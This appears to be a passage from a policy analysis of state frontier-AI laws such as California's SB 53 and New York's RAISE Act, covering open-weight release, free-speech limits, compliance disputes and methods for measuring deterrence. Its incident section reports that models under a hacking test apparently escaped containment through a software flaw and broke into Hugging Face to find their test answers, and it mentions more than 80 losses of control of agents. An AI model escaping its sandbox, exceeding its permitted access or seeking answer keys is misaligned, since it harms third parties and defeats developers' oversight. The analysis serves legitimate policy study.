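A ban on publishing weights would be much easier to challenge. Open weights have no equivalent of separate herds, because anyone can copy a file from Nevada to California. A developer obeying a California ban would have to withhold its model from the whole country. The state would answer that a ban limited to downloads inside California would protect nobody. That is reasonable as policy, but the state would be conceding that the law works only by governing releases everywhere.

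#### "Developed, deployed, or operating" in New York

The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Suppose a Texas company trains a model in Texas and posts the weights online. It has not developed the model in New York, and it could dispute whether it has deployed it there. But once someone in New York downloads and runs a copy, the model is operating in the state, which would bring the company under the law even if it has no staff or customers there.

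The registration rule in the amended act uses similar verbs but applies them to the developer's own conduct. Someone else's use of the model would not trigger the rule, although the developer's posting the weights for everyone, including New Yorkers, probably would.

A court also needs authority over the company itself. Under the Constitution's due process guarantee, a company must generally have formed its own connection with a state before that state's courts can hear a case about what it did elsewhere. Meta and Google plainly have such connections with New York, but a small laboratory that posted model weights online and sold nothing might not. A drafter could avoid much of this dispute by limiting the law to developers that train a model in the state, do business there or deliberately offer weights to its residents.

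### The First Amendment and a ban on publication

In the 1990s the federal government required a license to export strong encryption software and counted posting the code online as an export. Three people sued, arguing that the rules violated their freedom of speech.

| Case | What the government restricted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) | A disk of code, although the same code was exportable in a printed book | The trial court assumed that the code was speech and upheld the restriction |
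| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) | A mathematician's encryption program | A panel held that source code was speech and the licensing system unlawful, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case |
| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | A law professor's website | The appeals court held that source code was speech and sent the case back for further review |

The government relaxed its rules before either appeal settled the question. In 2001, another appeals court accepted in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that code was speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did.

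These cases only partly help open developers. Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Supporters of such a right can reply that nobody reads the numbers in a digital recording of a symphony either, and that researchers exchange weights in their scientific work.

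Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it generally does, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib argues that it does not. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech.

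If releasing a model is not protected speech, a state needs little more than a rational reason to ban it. If it is protected, the wording of the ban matters, because courts are more tolerant of a law aimed at what software does than of one aimed at the ideas it conveys. A ban on models that can break into computer networks by themselves looks like a rule about function, while a ban on models that explain how to make a pathogen looks more like a rule about content. A state can usually defend a rule about content only by showing that nothing less restrictive would work, so the biological risks that most worry supporters of prevention may be the harder ones to regulate through a ban.

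Requiring an official's permission before publication is riskier still, because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints on speech. A statute that names the tests and failing scores would leave officials less discretion than one that forbids "unreasonable risk". If a state does require approval, it should set a short deadline for the decision and allow quick court review.

### Compelled disclosure

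A reporting requirement doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights, but it does compel the developer to speak, which the First Amendment also limits. States have the most freedom to require businesses to give factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has recently found that disclosure laws for social media violated the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that California probably could not make platforms report how they define categories such as hate speech.

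A challenger could say the same about SB 53, since people disagree about whether AI poses catastrophic risks. California could reply that a company describing its own safety tests resembles a manufacturer describing a product more than a platform explaining its views on political speech. The release date and supported languages are plainly factual. The summaries of risk assessments are more open to challenge, because a company has to judge what might happen. A drafter could make them less so by requiring the company to disclose its tests, methods and results, and letting it decide whether to call the model safe.

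This dispute affects developers of hosted and open models equally. If a court struck down compelled reports but held that model weights are not speech, a state would have more power to ban a model's release than to require a report on it.

### Weights hosted abroad

SB 53 also covers foreign companies. But a laboratory with no offices, customers or assets in the United States could publish weights from a server in another country, where anyone in California could still download them, and ignore a fine.

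A state has more power over businesses within its borders. It can set rules for companies that run foreign weights commercially, but a duty on download sites may conflict with federal law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents states from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. A site could argue that this protection covers uploaded weights, which might defeat a state order to remove them.

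A state law that singled out Chinese models would raise another problem, because the Constitution leaves foreign policy and foreign trade mainly to the federal government. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law penalizing companies that did business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A test that applied to developers of every nationality would be easier to defend. It still would not remove a model from a foreign server, so a state can expect to control at most domestic releases and commercial use within its borders.

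### Coordination among states

States can reduce conflicts between their laws without waiting for Congress. CSIS finds that they already agree on the main duties and differ mostly on definitions and scope. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored Utah's HB 286, co-leads a national task force on state AI policy with a Vermont Democrat.

SB 53 also prevents a patchwork inside California by overriding local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Without that clause, a city could have tried to restrict a release that the state allowed.

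The act lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses this option must tell the office, and violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The option does not cover frameworks or transparency reports. Other states could also accept a report filed in any state with equivalent rules. An open developer that learned of an attack from a newspaper could then file one report within 72 hours instead of several on different forms.

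### One federal rule or state experiments

The industry's first argument for a single rule is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, not just the few on frontier safety, so it is a poor guide to the cost of SB 53.

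The practical argument is better. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that CCIA president Matt Schruers told a panel on December 1 that inconsistent rules weigh most on smaller businesses and may drive some services out of a state. An open developer cannot leave a state in this way. The federal government also controls exports and foreign policy, so it could do more than any state about weights from abroad.

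Federal power can also threaten open release. The Institute for Law & AI objects that federal officials have been using legally questionable powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company affected. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a statute could therefore give developers legal protection as well as new duties.

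Fiefia told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His second point applies to the June draft, since the July bill has no end date. The July bill supports his first point, because much of it follows state models. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's, its audits resemble those in Illinois, and its verification organizations share a name and a basic design with those in California's SB 813. Butler wants Congress to keep doing this by matching the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, although he plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah.

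The description of states as laboratories comes from a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Disclosure rules suit this kind of experiment well. Legislators can compare California's 15-day incident reports with New York's 72-hour ones and see which are more useful. But if a state ban on open release worked at all, people in the other 49 states would lose access to the model too.

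## Checking whether the law works and whether open release continues

SB 53 completes its first year in force on December 31, 2026. Senator Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Since then, a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of several violations, and a serious incident has exposed a gap in the reporting rules. There is much less evidence about whether open release has continued.

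### What developers published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. The framework, which is separate from the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy, describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces threats from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first, Anthropic posted it on a portal that made the text hard to download or copy. Drafters could prevent this by requiring an ordinary downloadable file.

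OpenAI also has two documents, its Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework that it published in May 2026. The law firm ZwillGen had advised that SB 53 would require large developers to compile their policies into one framework. With two documents, a company can argue that only one creates legal commitments, and outsiders may not know which one to check.

OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made its first accusation in February, alleging that OpenAI had released such a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safety report released with the model had clarified it.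 A framework does little to restrain a release if the company can decide what the framework means on release day. A statute could make such clarifications apply only to later models.

In September, Midas raised a complaint that is easier to check. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article relaying Fortune's reporting, reports that the May framework calls for assigning a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Midas found no such levels in the documents for the June preview of GPT-5.6, the full version in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI denies breaking the law and says it evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework. Midas objects that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

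Even if Midas is right about the missing levels, OpenAI may not have violated SB 53. The company could have assigned the levels without publishing them, and the act requires it to publish only summaries of its assessments. To avoid this kind of dispute, a legislature could require each developer to designate one document as its framework and report each model's result under every category in it.

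The Midas complaints partly support the prediction about enforcement in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), because an outside group, not the state, did the checking. But they also show that disclosure is useful, since Midas could compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's published commitments.

Outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate for the first year because California has no register of frontier developers, so they can't be sure how many should have published a framework. Researchers had scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria by March 2026, but a high score for a framework doesn't prove that the company follows it. Measuring compliance would require checking whether each transparency report came out on time and contained everything the act requires, and whether the company kept its own commitments.

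Companies can also weaken those commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger limits. SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to include a promise to pause.

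### The incident that SB 53 missed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the most important test of the law's reporting rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models could reach the outside world only through a service that fetched software packages. KQED reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

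KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the event to the state. Without a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading may be too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI's test was about hacking. The state could argue that the models deceived OpenAI to escape, while OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception. Whether a developer must report an event this serious shouldn't depend on that argument.

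California Attorney General Rob Bonta later obtained more information through an investigation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI reported this figure itself, and it doesn't mean there were 80 successful cyberattacks.

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized summaries in 2027, according to the Reason Foundation. When KQED examined the issue in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other companies may have had no such incidents or chosen not to disclose them.

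In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the proposal, which would require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A developer of open models could comply because it controls its own tests. Drafters would need to limit the duty to copies the developer runs, or it might be read to cover other people's tests of downloaded copies.

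The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote treats SB 53 as a first step and lists better information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks. Its contributors know the subject well, but some now have a stake in it. One writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Reason Foundation, which wants the law to stay narrow, praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks. This break-in demonstrated such a risk, so by that standard the case for covering similar ones is now stronger.

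### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It alleges that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

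The case does not directly test SB 53, which has its own penalties. A violation of SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

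The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, though a court could count violations differently. The state is also seeking an order changing OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. Either remedy could matter much more than the penalty to a company of OpenAI's size.

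The lawsuit concerns experiments on OpenAI's own systems, not the publication of weights. It could still make open developers more cautious, because neither of the two laws has a compute threshold or an exception for small companies. If open releases decline after November 2026, researchers will have to consider the lawsuit as a possible cause alongside SB 53.

### Open releases before and after January 2026

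Some well-known releases from before and after SB 53 took effect show how little can be concluded so far.

| Model | Developer | Release | Weights | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open | Well below 10^26 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 2026 | Closed | No confirmed figure |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 2026 | Open | No confirmed figure |
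| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Summer 2026 | Open | Depends on its training token count |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Summer 2026 | Open | Depends on its training token count |

These examples are not a full count, and the law may not cover some of the developers. It very probably covers OpenAI, but it covers Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai only if they have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

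Open release has continued since January, including by Meta. But publishing a model below the 10^26 threshold does not test the duty to write a transparency report. The law's effect on open-weight models above the threshold remains untested until someone confirms that one has come out since the law took effect.

Confirming that no open models exceeded the threshold would not prove that the law had deterred anyone. The models that Epoch AI or CSIS had placed above the threshold by mid-2026, such as Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, all came out as hosted models, and most preceded the law. If companies released no open models that large before 2026, the number could not fall afterward.

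A simple calculation shows how weak a single year's evidence would be. Suppose developers would publish an average of λ open models above the threshold each year if the law did not exist, and that each decision is independent. The chance of seeing none in a year is then:

P(0) = e^(−λ)

If releases average one a year, 37% of years would have none. That falls to 14% with an average of two and 5% with an average of three. A year without a release would therefore be good evidence that the law deterred releases only if there was reason to expect about three or more.

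### Why a developer might keep a model closed

Meta was subject to the same state law, SB 53, when it kept Muse Spark closed and when it released Muse Glimmer's weights. Even if Spark is above the law's threshold and Glimmer is below it, SB 53 probably doesn't explain the different decisions, because Meta would have to publish a transparency report for Spark whether it hosted the model or released the weights. Keeping the weights private would remove almost none of Meta's obligations under the act. It could reduce Meta's exposure to negligence claims over modified copies, but that exposure existed before SB 53.

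Training also costs much more than compliance probably would. Under the assumptions used earlier for fine-tuning, renting the computing for 10^26 operations would cost about $144 million. A $3 million compliance bill would add about 2%.

Industry statements about the law are mixed. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned legislators before the vote that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is California's environmental review law, which began as a simple requirement and led to long legal battles over construction. The two laws differ in an important way, because private groups can sue under CEQA but only the Attorney General can enforce a developer's reporting duties under SB 53. Less than a year after its warning, OpenAI asked the state to expand SB 53.

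Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Meta called SB 53 a constructive step when Newsom signed it, while Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could slow innovation and help the largest companies. Neither statement shows what happened to any particular release. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror industry practice. If so, companies were already doing much of what the law requires, and researchers should expect it to have only a small effect on safety or openness.

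To find the real reason for a closed release, researchers can look at what else changed.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cost | Only covered developers hold back, and only with models above the threshold | The same company's uncovered models close too |
| Commercial strategy | The company starts selling access to a product that open weights would undercut | It publishes equally valuable models |
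| Security concerns | The decision follows a bad test result or a serious incident | It made the decision before testing |
| Training expense | The company releases fewer models of every kind | Hosted releases continue at the same pace |

A company may have several reasons at once, and it may prefer to blame a law or cite safety when its main concern is revenue. Public statements alone can't establish which reason matters most, as the dispute over Anthropic's refusal to sign the open-weight letter showed.

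### How to measure deterrence

A sound study would start with every general-purpose model that a developer trained itself and either hosted or published from the start of 2024. Researchers would count all versions from one training run as a single release, because a company can post a dozen compressed copies of the same model. For each release, they would record the training compute, the dates of the hosted and open versions, the license, and the developer's status under SB 53. They would leave out small fine-tunes of other companies' models, because such fine-tunes are numerous and mostly outside the law.

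The best comparison is between a company's models above the threshold and its models just below it, which helps separate the law's effect from a change in the company's general strategy. A second comparison could use American developers that publish weights but have never trained a model above 10^26. Chinese laboratories are less suitable because they have different commercial reasons to publish, but they can show whether openness is changing worldwide.

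#### Delays

Researchers can measure delay as the number of days between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights. They can then subtract the change among uncovered developers from the change among covered ones:

Effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

Suppose the typical delay rises from 60 to 120 days among covered developers and from 50 to 80 days among the others. The increases are 60 and 30 days, so the law's estimated effect is the difference, 30 days. The other 30 days probably come from something that affects both groups, such as concern about cyberattacks. This estimate is valid only if delays in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the law, which researchers should check with data from before the law.

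If a model's hosted version came out two months ago and the model is still closed, researchers know only that the delay before open release is at least two months. Leaving the model out would make delays look shorter than they are, and counting it as permanently closed would exaggerate the law's effect.

Newsom signed SB 53 three months before it took effect, so a company could have moved a release up to 2025 to get ahead of the law. Comparing only December with January could then make a temporary drop in releases look like a lasting one. New York's law begins on January 1, 2027, and from then on researchers will have trouble separating its effect from California's.

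#### Smaller models and restrictive licenses

A company might keep publishing weights for some models but not for its best ones. Researchers can track this by dividing the training compute of its largest open model by that of its largest hosted model. If the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.2 after the law takes effect, and does not fall at comparable companies the law doesn't cover, the law may be one cause. Researchers can also check whether an unusual number of models are trained with just under 10^26 operations. Both tests require compute figures that SB 53 does not make developers publish.

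Licenses are easier to check because they are public. Meta's license for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, withheld rights from people and companies based in the European Union. A similar exclusion for Californians would be a clear sign that open release was becoming more restricted, even though it could not keep the files out of the state. Researchers should also look for new bans on modification and for releases limited to approved users.

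None of these methods detects a model that a company canceled before announcing it. The state could ask large developers each year, in confidence, whether they had canceled, delayed or restricted an open release, and why. Because companies have an interest in blaming regulation, the questions should ask when the decision was made, which legal duty led to it, and how much money and staff time the company expected that duty to require. The answers would be more credible if an auditor could compare them with company records from the time.

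### Signs that the law is too weak or too heavy

Most of the evidence from the first year suggests that SB 53's reporting and verification rules are too weak. There isn't yet enough evidence on open release to show whether the law is too burdensome, so legislators should decide now which results would lead them to change it.

| Sign | Evidence in the first year | Drafting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak: serious incidents fall outside the reporting duty | The Hugging Face break-in, on KQED's reading | Cover unauthorized access to other people's systems by models the developer runs, including during tests |
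| Too weak: nobody can tell which promise applies | The dispute over OpenAI's two frameworks | Require one designated framework, with a result for each category in it |
| Too weak: the state learns important facts only by investigating | OpenAI's account of more than 80 losses of control | Require summaries of containment failures, with independent checks |
| Too weak: an open release rests on tests of the unmodified model | No confirmed case above the threshold | Require tests of modified versions before publication |
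| Too heavy: models cluster just below 10^26 | Not measurable without more compute figures | Ease the duty that companies are avoiding, and apply the rest gradually |
| Too heavy: open versions come out later only at covered companies | Not yet measured | Let companies reuse the hosted model's report, adding only what open release changes |
| Too heavy: developers withhold weights because of copies they can't control | No confirmed case | State that no duty requires control of those copies |
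| Too heavy: small developers cancel releases over paperwork | No confirmed case | Provide a standard form and pay for required tests |

When a company withholds a model after finding a serious danger, that doesn't show the law is too strict, and people who want to prevent some open releases would count it as a success. Their opponents could still object if the danger was small or a similar model was already public. A study should therefore record the test results and available alternatives for each withheld release, because a count alone doesn't show whether withholding a model was a useful precaution or an unnecessary loss.

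Legislators should also fit each remedy to the problem. Raising the compute threshold might encourage a few open releases, but it would also exempt hosted models and would not fix a badly drafted duty. Requiring every developer to report more might reveal more incidents, but it would burden small open developers whose own tests had caused none. The Hugging Face case supports a narrower change, because the missing report concerned a developer's own tests, not anyone's use of published weights.
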